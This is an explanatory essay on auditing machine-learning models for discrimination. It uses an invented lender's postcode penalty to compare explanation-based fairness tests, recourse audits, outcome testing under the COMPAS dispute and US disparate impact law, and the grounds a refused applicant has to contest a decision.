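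Wang and colleagues also tried adjusting the existing networks to make their predictions less sensitive to the identified inputs. This lowered accuracy more, to an average of 81.5%. The method is based on a technique that Dimanov and colleagues used in 2020 to make a protected attribute look unimportant in explanations while the model's results stayed unfair. Wang and colleagues also applied it to proxies, and outcome gaps narrowed in their tests, but a lower attribution alone doesn't prove to an auditor that an adjustment has worked.

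Despite its success with "relationship", GPF_FAE would probably miss the invented lender's postcode penalty. It matches applicants partly by postcode, so an applicant from B who lives in the penalised area would usually be paired with someone from A who lives there too. Both lose a point for the same reason, so their explanations match. In Wang and colleagues' artificial data, the proxy almost determines a person's group, so even the closest pairs differ in their proxy values and their explanations. The test can therefore detect a proxy that nearly separates two groups but may miss one shared by 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

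### When fair reasons and fair results conflict

Wang and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on the COMPAS data. Its process passed their fairness test, with a score of 0.619 on GPF_FAE, but its results failed because the rate at which it predicted reoffending differed by 24 percentage points between African-American defendants and others. They allow a difference of at most 10 points.

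The network had race as an input, which few people in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' 2016 survey considered fair. Race had no clear effect on its predictions, so Wang and colleagues treat the network as a counterexample to judging a process by its inputs. The example shows that a model can have a protected attribute as an input and barely use it, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a court should never consider race, however little difference it makes.

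In a follow-up, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, trained networks to have a fair process from the start. They gave each network a penalty for explaining matched people differently, so that it minimised

prediction error + α × average difference between the explanations in each pair

With α at 0.5, average GPF_FAE across seven datasets rose from 0.16 to 0.92, and accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5%. The average gap between groups in favourable predictions fell from 19 to 12 percentage points, although the gap grew slightly on the COMPAS data.

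They then tried the opposite, using three standard methods to equalise the two groups' results. This considerably narrowed the gaps in results, but GPF_FAE stayed close to zero on most datasets. The process became unfair on the COMPAS and law school data, where it had previously been fair. The networks had compensated for bias in the data by counting membership of the disadvantaged group in a person's favour.

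The invented lender could do something similar. The postcode lowers the scores of members of B by an average of 0.8 points and those of members of A by an average of 0.2, so adding 0.6 points to the score of everyone in B would cancel the difference. But members of B who live elsewhere would gain 0.6 points to offset a penalty they never received, and members of A who live in the postcode would still lose a full point. Some people would call this a fair correction and others a second injustice. GPF_FAE can reveal that a lender is making this adjustment, but it can't determine whether the adjustment is fair.

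Wang and colleagues also conclude that an unfair process affects results more than biased data does. The evidence for this is weaker because they chose how unfair to make the process in their experiments, and a less unfair process might have affected results less than the biased data did.

### Using Shapley values to divide up a gap

If a lender knows that its average scores or approval rates differ between two groups, it can use Shapley values to see which inputs the difference comes from. Wang and colleagues cite *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) as an example of work that attributes measures of outcome fairness to individual inputs.

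The simplest version relies on the fact that each person's SHAP values add up to the difference between their score and the overall average. When one group's average is subtracted from the other's, the overall average cancels out, which leaves

gap = Σ (average φᵢ in group B − average φᵢ in group A)

where φᵢ is the SHAP value of input i. Suppose the invented lender's applicants have these averages:

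| | Group A | Group B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.2 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Debt | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Postcode | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Score | 2.1 | 0.9 | −1.2 |

The postcode accounts for half of the gap. LimeOut and GPF_FAE would probably both miss this, but this calculation makes it obvious because it uses the applicants' groups and doesn't match applicants on postcode first.

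The lender can divide a gap in approval rates in the same way if it explains the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of the score. The contributions then add up to the gap in demographic parity. To divide a gap in equal opportunity, it would average only over people who would repay, but it doesn't know whether most refused applicants would have repaid.

The result doesn't show which part of a gap is unjust. Income accounts for a third of this gap. A lender may have good reason to consider income, but the groups' incomes may differ because employers discriminate. Contributions can also offset each other. If another input favoured B by 1.2 points, the total gap would be zero, and a lender that looked only at the total would have no reason to examine the postcode.

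The division also depends on how SHAP treats unknown inputs. In the earlier example, the lender records ethnicity but gives it no weight. The version of SHAP that fills in unknown inputs from all applicants would attribute the full 0.6 points to the postcode, while Lundberg and Lee's own definition would attribute half of them to ethnicity. A lender accused of penalising people for their ethnicity would much prefer the first version, though a claimant might prefer the second.

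The contributions also do not predict what would happen if the lender removed an input and retrained its model. Without the postcode, the new model might give more weight to another proxy, and the gap might shrink by much less than 0.6.

### FACTS: comparing the cost of recourse

Two groups can have equal approval rates even if refused members of one group would find it much harder to qualify next time than refused members of the other. Researchers measure this difficulty with counterfactuals, which are changes to a person's details that would reverse the decision. A person's recourse cost is the difficulty of the easiest such change, and a group's burden is the average recourse cost of its refused members.

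*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) shows that comparing groups by the average cost of the changes they need for a better decision can mislead. In its example, a company's model turns down ten employees for promotion, five from each of two races. The average cost is 2 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, which suggests that the second is worse off. But one person with a cost of 6 raises the second average. If changes that cost more than 2 are unrealistic, 80% of the employees from the second race can still get promoted and only 60% of those from the first, so the first race is worse off.

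Their tool, FACTS, therefore starts from possible changes, which they call actions, and counts how many people each would help:

effectiveness of action a for group G = members of G whom a would get approved ÷ all refused members of G

An auditor can then compare the groups in several ways, including:

- **Equal effectiveness:** the same share of each group can get approved through at least one of the actions.
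- **Equal effectiveness within a budget:** the same share can do so at or below a given cost.
- **Equal choice:** the same number of actions work for at least a set share of each group.

These tests can disagree. Suppose the invented lender refuses ten people from each group, all with debts of at least 20,000. Eight from A and five from B score 0, one point short of approval, and the rest score −1. Paying off 10,000 would get 80% of A approved but only 50% of B, while paying off 20,000 would get everyone approved. The lender therefore meets the test of equal effectiveness if applicants have no budget limit, but fails it if each can pay off only 10,000. It also fails the test of equal choice if an action counts only when it works for at least 60% of a group, since A then has two such actions and B has one.

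Equal effectiveness and equal choice can be tested without rating how difficult each action is. Kavouras and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it is hard to judge whether gaining a qualification is more difficult than earning a higher salary, and the verdict can depend on the answer. Somebody still has to decide which actions to include. If the auditor of the invented lender had considered only the smaller repayment, the lender would have failed on equal effectiveness too.

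FACTS also searches for subgroups, such as people with a certain level of education, in which the two groups' prospects differ most. In one audit, a related tool, *FACEGroup* (2024), divided each of two groups into subgroups and found that the Black subgroup faced the greatest barriers in both. Comparing only the two whole groups could easily have missed this.

Recourse audits can reveal disadvantages that don't show up in approval rates, but they don't show whether the original refusals were justified. They also tend to assume that the same change is equally hard for everyone, although paying off a debt of 10,000 is much harder for someone with no savings or family help.

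### Fair Recourse for All: making the advice equal

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, use the same measures to generate advice instead of auditing a model. Their software searches for a set of up to five actions that works about equally well for two groups. It uses reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out changes to the set and learns from a numerical reward. One version of the reward is

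average success rate + number of useful actions − difference between the groups' success rates − average size of the changes

with an adjustable weight on each term. Other versions reward giving both groups the same number of workable actions.

The researchers tested this on models that predict income, a criminal justice risk score and Alzheimer's disease. On the income data, the suggested actions worked for at least 96% of both racial groups in every test. On the Alzheimer's data, when the software had to find actions that each worked for most people, it succeeded for only about 61% of each sex. Across all the tests, the gap between groups ranged from 0 to 11.1 percentage points.

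Some of the suggested changes are not steps anyone could take. For the criminal justice model, one of the two inputs the software is allowed to change is a person's age at their latest arrest. For Alzheimer's, it can change scores on tests of memory and daily functioning, but patients can't simply choose to score higher. A 95% success rate for changing the model's prediction with altered data therefore doesn't show that 95% of people could change their own result.

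Giving equally effective advice to everyone a lender refuses doesn't make its model fair, because the model could still refuse far more people from one group. To avoid making unfair models look fair, Ezzeddine and colleagues first trained their models to keep the differences in outcomes between groups below 10 percentage points. A lender that used the software without this step could truthfully report equal recourse while its approval rates remained very unequal.

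## The view that results should be tested instead of reasons

A regulator can check for unequal approval rates without asking for an explanation. Suppose it looks at all the invented lender's applicants with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 20,000. Those outside the penalised postcode get the loan, and those in it don't. If these applicants are spread across the town like everyone else, the lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a disparate impact ratio of 0.25. A feature attribution for any of these decisions would attribute nothing to ethnicity, because it isn't an input.

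### Running the model instead of reading it

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. They accept that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, but an investigator can run it to see what it does. A manager accused of discrimination may lie or may not know the real reason for a choice. They cite an eye-tracking study in which hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on each CV.

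The regulator could take the same applicants' files, change every address to one outside the postcode and run the model again. Everyone would then score 1, and the ratio would rise from 0.25 to 1. Without seeing the formula, the regulator would know that the postcode caused the gap.

An investigator who has the training data can also test the choices made in building a model. The people who build it choose the outcome it predicts, the inputs it may use and the past cases it learns from. Kleinberg and colleagues show that any discrimination in the model can be divided among these choices. For example, a police force choosing recruits could train a model to predict either the arrests they will make or their rapport with the community, and the two models would favour different people. An investigator could train both and compare how many women each would select. The investigator could also repeat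 the force's own training procedure. If the repeat produced a much more accurate model, somebody might have tampered with the original.

Testing results requires a good deal of transparency, though not to the applicant. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make organisations store their training data and every other component of the model for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

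In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue that publishing source code would not solve the problem. A machine-learning system's code contains the learning method, not the rule it learned. Experts also miss faults in code they can read. The Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed for two years in software that anyone could inspect. Explaining each decision to the person concerned has a different weakness, because discrimination is a pattern across many people and each applicant sees only one case. Someone who benefits when the rules aren't followed also has little reason to report it.

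Kroll and colleagues don't think testing is enough either. Testers can try only some of the possible inputs, and the results may not show why a program treated two people differently. They would rather have systems designed to be checked. The lender could make a cryptographic commitment to its formula, which would keep the formula secret but expose any later change to it. The lender could then prove that each decision followed the formula, still without revealing it. This would rule out favouritism but not the postcode penalty, because the lender applies that to everyone.

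Testing answers some questions better than others. A regulator needs only a good sample of real applicants to estimate approval rates, but it would need luck or access to the model's workings to find out whether the model does something strange to one applicant in 100,000.

### Whether less reliance on protected attributes brings fairer results

Many people who use explanations to look for unfairness assume that a model that relies less on sex or race will treat groups more equally. Tests of LimeOut gave this assumption little support, because reliance on these traits fell but most gaps in outcomes hardly changed.

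Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) explain in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* why simply dropping a protected attribute can fail. Suppose the lender's managers used to deduct one point from every member of group B and nothing for the postcode, and that income and debt are unrelated to ethnicity or postcode. People in the postcode, 80% of whom belong to B, would have lost 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.2 for people elsewhere. A model trained on these scores without ethnicity would therefore learn a postcode penalty of 0.6 points that no manager applied.

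Their remedy is to include the attribute during training and then average it away:

score(x) = Σ P(z) × f(x, z)

Here f is the model trained with the protected attribute, x is the applicant's other data and P(z) is the share of applicants who belong to group z. In the example, f deducts a point for B and nothing for A. Since the groups are the same size, everyone loses half a point and the postcode has no effect.

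Grabowicz and colleagues tried this with logistic regression on the COMPAS, German credit and Adult census data. To strengthen the racial bias in the COMPAS data, they first deleted 500 records of black defendants who hadn't reoffended. SHAP measurements showed that the protected attribute had no influence on the new models and that its two closest correlates kept their previous influence. Yet most of the rival methods, several of which aim directly at equal results, left smaller gaps between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. Those rivals either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of a correlated input, and they were significantly less accurate.

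This result is unsurprising because the method corrects only for the direct use of ethnicity in past decisions. If people in the postcode do default more often, whatever their ethnicity, the method leaves the penalty unchanged and the ratio stays at 0.25. Grabowicz and colleagues point out that the law may allow a business to use an input like this if it needs to. Someone who judges the lender by its approval rates will be less satisfied with the unchanged ratio.

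Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, measured what happens when a model loses a protected attribute. They trained random forests to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000, using the Adult data from 1994 and newer census surveys from California and Louisiana. Then they retrained each model without sex, and separately without race. The table gives the gaps in the share of people predicted to have high incomes, in percentage points:

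| Data | Men minus women, all inputs | Men minus women, without sex | White minus black, all inputs | White minus black, without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 1994 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| California, 2023 | 10.8 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Louisiana, 2023 | 25.6 | 12.9 | 26.1 | 15.5 |

Accuracy fell by less than three points in every case. The gap between men and women halved in Louisiana but barely changed in the Adult data, probably because the Adult data contain better substitutes for sex. The "relationship" input gained weight after sex was removed, as it had in one of the LimeOut tests, and so did marital status. In the newer data, sex was mainly correlated with occupation.

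With only three datasets, the same experiments give only weak evidence of how well explanations predict the size of a gap in results. LIME's attributions for sex differed most between men and women in Louisiana, then in the Adult data, then in California, which matches the order of the gaps. SHAP showed by far the smallest difference in the Adult data, although the gap there was 1.5 times California's. An auditor who relied on SHAP would have worried least about the Adult model, and could have avoided that mistake by counting predictions.

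In the most extensive of these studies, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 versions of common explanation methods on language models that detect hate speech by labeling online comments as toxic or harmless. For each comment, they swapped the words that name a group, such as "black" and "white", and measured how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether explanations of the original prediction had given those words a lot of weight.

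Within a single model, the best explanation methods were good at identifying comments whose predictions depended on group words. In one test on 4,000 comments, changing the group words moved predictions by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half where those words had the highest attributions, and by 0.09 points in the other half. Explanations were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No explanation method consistently did as well as swapping the words in a few hundred comments and measuring the effect, which also often takes less computing power.

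The swap test itself measures reliance, so a good score doesn't guarantee equal results. When Wang and colleagues trained the language model BERT on extra copies of comments with the group words exchanged, the average effect of a racial swap fell from 3.17 points to 0.50. But the gap between the model's miss rates for toxic comments mentioning black people and for those mentioning white people grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

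The researchers had more success when they penalised models during training for giving weight to group words. This narrowed several gaps between groups, usually with little loss of accuracy. The explanations helped, but the researchers used tests of results to decide how to apply them. They chose the strength of the penalty by measuring fairness on held-out comments, and they think this is why they did better than earlier researchers who had chosen it by accuracy alone.

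A model may even need to use race to produce fairer results. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a university that considers teachers' recommendations. If teachers write weaker letters for black students than for equally able white ones, only a model given students' race can learn to correct for this. An audit based on attributions would flag that model and pass one that used the letters without correction. American law often forbids such a use of race, and Kleinberg and colleagues say the legal position in this example isn't entirely clear.

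### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender that wants more equal results can look for them directly. It trains many models with different inputs and settings, then compares their accuracy and approval rates. It can also build the comparison into the training by minimising

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' approval rates

and raising λ, the price of the gap, until accuracy falls too far. Suppose the lender's present model is right 81% of the time and has a disparate impact ratio of 0.6. If another model uses payment history instead of the postcode and is also right 81% of the time, with a ratio of 0.85, the lender has little excuse for keeping the old one. The wide gaps that Langlade and colleagues found between equally accurate models suggest that such alternatives are often available.

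American employment law gives these searches a legal purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. The requirements excluded black workers at a higher rate than white workers and were not significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held them unlawful even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Under the statute as Congress amended it in 1991, an employer that proves business necessity still loses if the claimant shows that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less discriminatory impact.

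The best evidence on lending tools comes from FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that tests financial technology. Its study with two Stanford professors, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), evaluated tools for diagnosing credit models from seven companies, including Zest AI, H2O.ai and Fiddler, along with several open-source ones. A short paper from the same project, with the same title, reports that the more automated tools, which search for a range of less discriminatory models, could improve measures of fairness. Like Krishnan, the paper treats transparency largely as a means to other goals. On that view, a lender that can find a fairer model by searching has less need to know which input caused the problem.

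A search can mislead if the lender has too little data. In the hate-speech study, the models with the smallest gaps between groups on one sample of comments were no more likely than randomly chosen models to have the smallest gaps on another. The samples used for choosing contained only 200 to 500 comments. A lender that tries hundreds of models on a small sample may pick one that did well by chance, so it should check that model on new applicants.

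### The COMPAS dispute and the conflict between measures

Anyone who compares results has to decide which results to compare. In 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its data give these approximate figures, where "flagged" means rated medium or high risk:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
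| Flagged, among those who didn't reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, made different claims about the tool's fairness, and both fit the data. ProPublica called it biased because black defendants who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who didn't. Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

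Mathematicians and computer scientists soon showed that the conflict is usually unavoidable. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend and t the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. Then

share of non-reoffenders flagged = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × t

A tool can catch the same share of reoffenders in two groups and be right about the same share of the people it flags. If the groups reoffend at different rates, it must then wrongly flag a different share of the people who don't reoffend in each group, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. For example, suppose 50 of 100 people reoffend in one group and 20 of 100 in another. The tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 30 reoffenders and 20 others, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 50 people who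 don't reoffend. In the second it flags 12 reoffenders and 8 others, so it wrongly flags 10% of the 80 people who don't reoffend.

A court therefore can't use an outcome test to judge whether COMPAS is fair until somebody decides which errors matter most. A defendant who would never have reoffended has good reason to care about the rate of wrongful flags, while a judge may care more that a flag indicates the same risk for everyone. The records also count someone as a reoffender only if the authorities charge them again. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, that affects every row of the table.

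This is a real difficulty, but it isn't a reason to prefer explanations, because even a perfect account of how COMPAS weighs its inputs would not have settled which error rate to equalise. The two sides knew exactly what they disagreed about because they had the figures. Kleinberg and colleagues see it as an advantage that using algorithms requires people to make such choices openly.

### What outcome tests need and what they leave out

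Outcome tests require data on which group each person belongs to, and many organisations don't collect it. An auditor can guess, but guesses can distort the result. If the invented lender's auditor assumed that everyone in the penalised postcode belonged to B and everyone else to A, the approval rate for applicants with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 20,000 would be 100% for "A" and zero for "B", so the ratio of B's rate to A's would be 0 instead of 0.25. Asking applicants for their ethnicity avoids this problem, but some will refuse to answer or will suspect the lender's motives.

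Tests of results can mislead when groups are small, even if the data are correct. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises auditors who calculate a single ratio and compare it with a fixed threshold such as 0.8. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in general and treats everyone alike. It still has about a one in six chance of approving four or fewer people in a subgroup of ten, such as older women from one minority. The ratio of the subgroup's approval rate to the general rate would then be 0.67 or less, and the auditor would report a problem that doesn't exist. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for the size of each group and show when there is too little data to reach a verdict.

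Equal approval rates can also hide inputs whose effects on a group offset each other. Ferrara describes a test for this that trains a second classifier to guess people's groups from their Shapley values alone. If the guesses beat chance, the model's reasons differ between the groups. The invented lender would fail, because its postcode attributions reveal where people live, which lets the second classifier guess their ethnicity correctly 80% of the time. It would fail even if it evened out its approval rates by favouring B in some other way, so the explanations can show a difference between groups that the rates miss. The test still requires knowing everyone's group.

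The most obvious weakness of testing results is that a refused applicant cannot learn the reasons from an approval rate. The rate can also misrepresent who loses out. A member of A who lives in the postcode is refused because of the same penalty as the neighbours from B, but is counted in the favoured group. The lender could raise the ratio to 1 by approving more members of B at random, and this applicant would still be refused without an explanation. New York City's audit law, which requires employers to publish such ratios, has the same weakness.

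### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

Outcome testing in America gets much of its practical force from disparate impact law, which the federal government has been trying to weaken since 2025. That April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by Crowell & Moring). According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC dropped its pending disparate impact cases a month later and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar claims. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) describes further steps by the Departments of Transportation and Labor.

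The most ambitious legal argument is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memo of 9 June on the main federal law against job discrimination. It argues that unequal results matter only as evidence that an employer probably meant to discriminate. In its view, liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race, which the Constitution forbids the government to encourage. An employer would therefore need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department gave aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores as examples of what businesses could use.

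*DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law remain available despite the memo. Crowell & Moring expect employers to try the memo's arguments in court. The memo covers employment but not credit, although the executive order covers both. If courts accepted the memo's reading, a ratio of 0.25 would rarely be enough to win a case, because even a weak link between postcodes and repayment would probably count as a rational business purpose.

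The memo would also require claimants to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and to identify an equally effective alternative with less impact. Someone with access to a classifier can do both unusually easily, by changing the postcodes and running the model again, then searching for a fairer model that is just as accurate. But the Office of Legal Counsel wants claimants to show causation as soon as they file their complaint. Rejected applicants would therefore need the test results before they could normally demand the company's records and run the test.

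Companies that test their own models face a different problem. The memo says that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and searching for a less discriminatory model might qualify. The memo relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. A lender that compares models before scoring anyone takes nothing away from a person who has already passed, so its position looks safer than New Haven's. Kroll and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the case in 2017 and advised organisations to design systems to avoid discrimination from the start.

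Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a Justice Department memo complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing will have no record of a gap between groups for a claimant to find in its files, but it will also have no warning of one before a rejected applicant sues.

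## The view that people need grounds to contest a decision

An audit of approval rates can show that a lender treats a group badly, but not that it was wrong to refuse a particular member. That person may not care much about the reasons for the refusal. The *transparency fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that people want an explanation when many, according to *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (2022), would rather the decision had never happened.

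An applicant who is refused a loan can seek a different result through recourse or contestation. Recourse means accepting the refusal as correct and applying again after becoming more likely to repay, for example by paying off 10,000 of debt. Contestation means arguing that the lender should have approved the original application because the applicant was already a good risk. If it succeeds, the decision changes but the applicant's actual chance of repaying does not.

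Recourse and contestation require different information. Huang and Grote point out that knowing a loan was refused because of age or ethnicity is useless for recourse, since applicants cannot change these traits to get a loan, but may be what a person needs to contest the refusal. They also describe recourse as cooperative and contestation as adversarial. A lender loses little by telling people how to become better customers, but it may become liable if it helps them prove a mistake.

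### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. Neither can observe this directly, so they distinguish three decisions:

- the normatively correct decision: approve if the person would in fact repay
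- the epistemically correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ
- the actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x is the person's true data and p(x) is the real probability that someone with those data repays. The lender has only x̃, the data on file, and p̂, its model's estimate of that probability. The threshold τ is the probability of repayment the lender requires.

Suppose the invented lender requires a repayment probability above 80%, and only 70% of people with the refused applicant's income, debt and postcode repay. Refusing them all is epistemically correct. But 70 out of every 100 such people would have repaid, and each of those refusals is normatively incorrect.

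Freiesleben and colleagues set out four levels of error that a person might be able to establish, from the strongest to the weakest:

| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether this person would repay | Overlooked facts |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what this person's data warrant | Equally good models that disagree; wrong data |
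| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | Counterfactuals or Anchors, plus intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone similar | LIME, plus intuition |

They argue that only the top two levels justify reversing a decision. The bottom two are weak evidence because most models make mistakes somewhere.

### Why an odd explanation may not be enough

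*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, gives what Freiesleben and colleagues consider the most detailed account of how explanations help people contest decisions. An explanation describes what a model does, and people use their intuitions to judge whether that makes sense. For example, if asking for a larger loan improves someone's chances of approval, something is probably wrong.

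Freiesleben and colleagues found an example of this in a decision tree they had trained on German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This counterfactual conflicts with the intuition that nearly identical applications should get the same answer. LIME also gave loan size a positive weight, contrary to the intuition that borrowing more shouldn't help.

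If the first intuition is right, the tree was wrong about one of the two loans, but its mistake could have been approving one rather than refusing the other. LIME's result does not even show that either decision was wrong. Suppose the true chance of repaying falls from 60% to 55% as the loan grows, while the model estimates that it rises from 50% to 55%. The model has the direction wrong, but a lender that requires an 80% chance would be right to refuse both loans.

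Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may have good reason to treat applicants of 17 and 18 differently, and very high incomes sometimes come from irregular work. Selbst and Barocas had doubts about relying on intuition, because people value machine learning partly for finding patterns that nobody would guess. They wanted organisations to document how and why they had built a model.

The tree was an extreme case. It was right 68% of the time on records in which 70% of borrowers were good risks, so a lender would have been right more often by approving everyone. A properly tested model would probably produce fewer conflicts this obvious.

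The argument about Anchors is less convincing. This method looks for a rule that is enough to determine the model's decision for almost all similar people. For the refused applicant, it might be "debt of at least 20,000 and a home in this postcode". The applicant might have a conflicting intuitive rule, that ten years in a steady job is sufficient reason to approve someone. Freiesleben and colleagues say that such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases, but the intuitive rule in their counterexample doesn't cover the person involved. If the intuitive rule is correct and does cover the applicant, the refusal itself is wrong. Their wider point still holds, because the applicant could make that argument from the intuitive rule and the refusal alone, without an Anchor.

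### Equally good models that disagree

Training a model involves many choices, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. With slightly different choices, the invented lender might have ended up with

score = income − debt

Under this formula, the refused applicant scores 3 − 2 = 1 and gets the loan. If the formula predicts repayment as accurately as the one with the postcode penalty, the lender has no evidence that it is worse. Researchers call a set of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, and they use the term predictive multiplicity when models in that set disagree about a particular person.

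Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the applicant's data are correct,

chance that the model is wrong about this person ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

Suppose the lender repeats its training procedure 100 times, and 40 of the models approve the applicant. Then 60 models are wrong if approval is the epistemically correct decision, and 40 are wrong if refusal is. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

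For this calculation, the lender has to draw models at random from those its procedure could have produced, without looking at the applicant's data, so that neither side can pick models that suit it. It also needs a reasonably large sample, because small samples tend to understate the disagreement, and a sample of one would always give a figure of zero.

This kind of evidence could help an applicant who suspects that the postcode is a proxy but can't prove who lives there. They would only need to show that the lender's choice of model was close to arbitrary in their case. But if people in the postcode default more often, models that don't penalize it will usually be less accurate, and the applicant can no longer show that the choice was close to arbitrary.

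Even strong disagreement among models is better evidence that a decision is doubtful than that it is wrong. In the example, 60 of the 100 models agree with the refusal, and Freiesleben and colleagues don't say how much disagreement should be enough to reverse a decision. If the lender approved every applicant its models disagreed about, it would lend to some people whose real chance of repaying is below 80%.

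It also matters why the models disagree. They may disagree only because the applicant is close to the threshold, with some estimates at 79% and others at 81%. Estimates that range from 50% to 95% suggest that the lender has too little information about people like this applicant. A sensible rule might be to send such cases to a person who can ask for more evidence.

### Wrong data and overlooked facts

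Wrong data are the least controversial ground for reversal. If the lender recorded a debt of 20,000 and the applicant owed only 10,000, the correct score was 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the lender can't defend the refusal without casting doubt on its own model. If the true debt was 18,000, the score rises only to 0.2 and the refusal stands. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data on file and run the model on a limited number of alternatives, so they can find out whether a mistake changed the decision.

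A counterfactual might reveal such a mistake, but only by luck. An applicant who learns that a debt of 10,000 would have been low enough will realise the lender has the wrong figure. But the letter might mention only the closest change, which for this applicant was a higher income. Huang and Grote reach the same conclusion about a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. It is easier and more reliable for the bank to ask the applicant to check the record.

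Sometimes the data are right but leave out something important. A program that accuses a student of cheating may not have the student's handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The invented lender doesn't ask about savings, and its applicant may have plenty. If 90% of people with the same income, debt, postcode and savings repay, the refusal is no longer correct once the lender considers the savings. Freiesleben and colleagues call such missing information overruling evidence. It's usually the closest an applicant can get to showing that they would have repaid, since nobody can observe repayment of a loan the lender never made.

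To support this, they appeal to the philosophical principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence, and offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. As stated, this result holds in general only when the decision threshold is 50%. Suppose 100 applicants each seem 82% likely to repay. A lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment approves them all, and 18 default. It then learns that 50 of them have a 79% chance of repaying and the other 50 have an 85% chance. It refuses the first 50, about 40 of whom would have repaid, and lends to the rest, of whom 7 or 8 default. The number of mistakes rises from 18 to about 47.

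The lender is still better off by its own standard, because a threshold of 80% implies that one default is as bad as four wrongful refusals. With mistakes weighted that way, more evidence never makes the lender's decisions worse on average. But an applicant can't assume that a lender with more information will turn away fewer good borrowers.

The lender also has no model that includes savings, so the applicant has to persuade someone that savings matter. Applicants will mention their savings but not a debt the lender missed, so a lender that accepts every favourable fact without asking about unfavourable ones will make too many bad loans.

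### Explanations as a reason to look again

Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals have serious limits, but they hold them to a lower standard. They say a decision is contestable if a person can get evidence strong enough to trigger a review, whether or not it is strong enough to overturn the decision. The German applicant could easily meet this standard. A lender that would refuse a loan of 1,344 marks but approve one of 1,382 should review the case, even if it ends up refusing both.

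Counterfactuals are most useful when they involve a trait that the decision-maker had no right to consider. Huang and Grote imagine that Kenji, a rejected job applicant, would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change might report only the experience, but Kenji can use the counterfactual about race to challenge the decision, whether or not it involves the smallest change.

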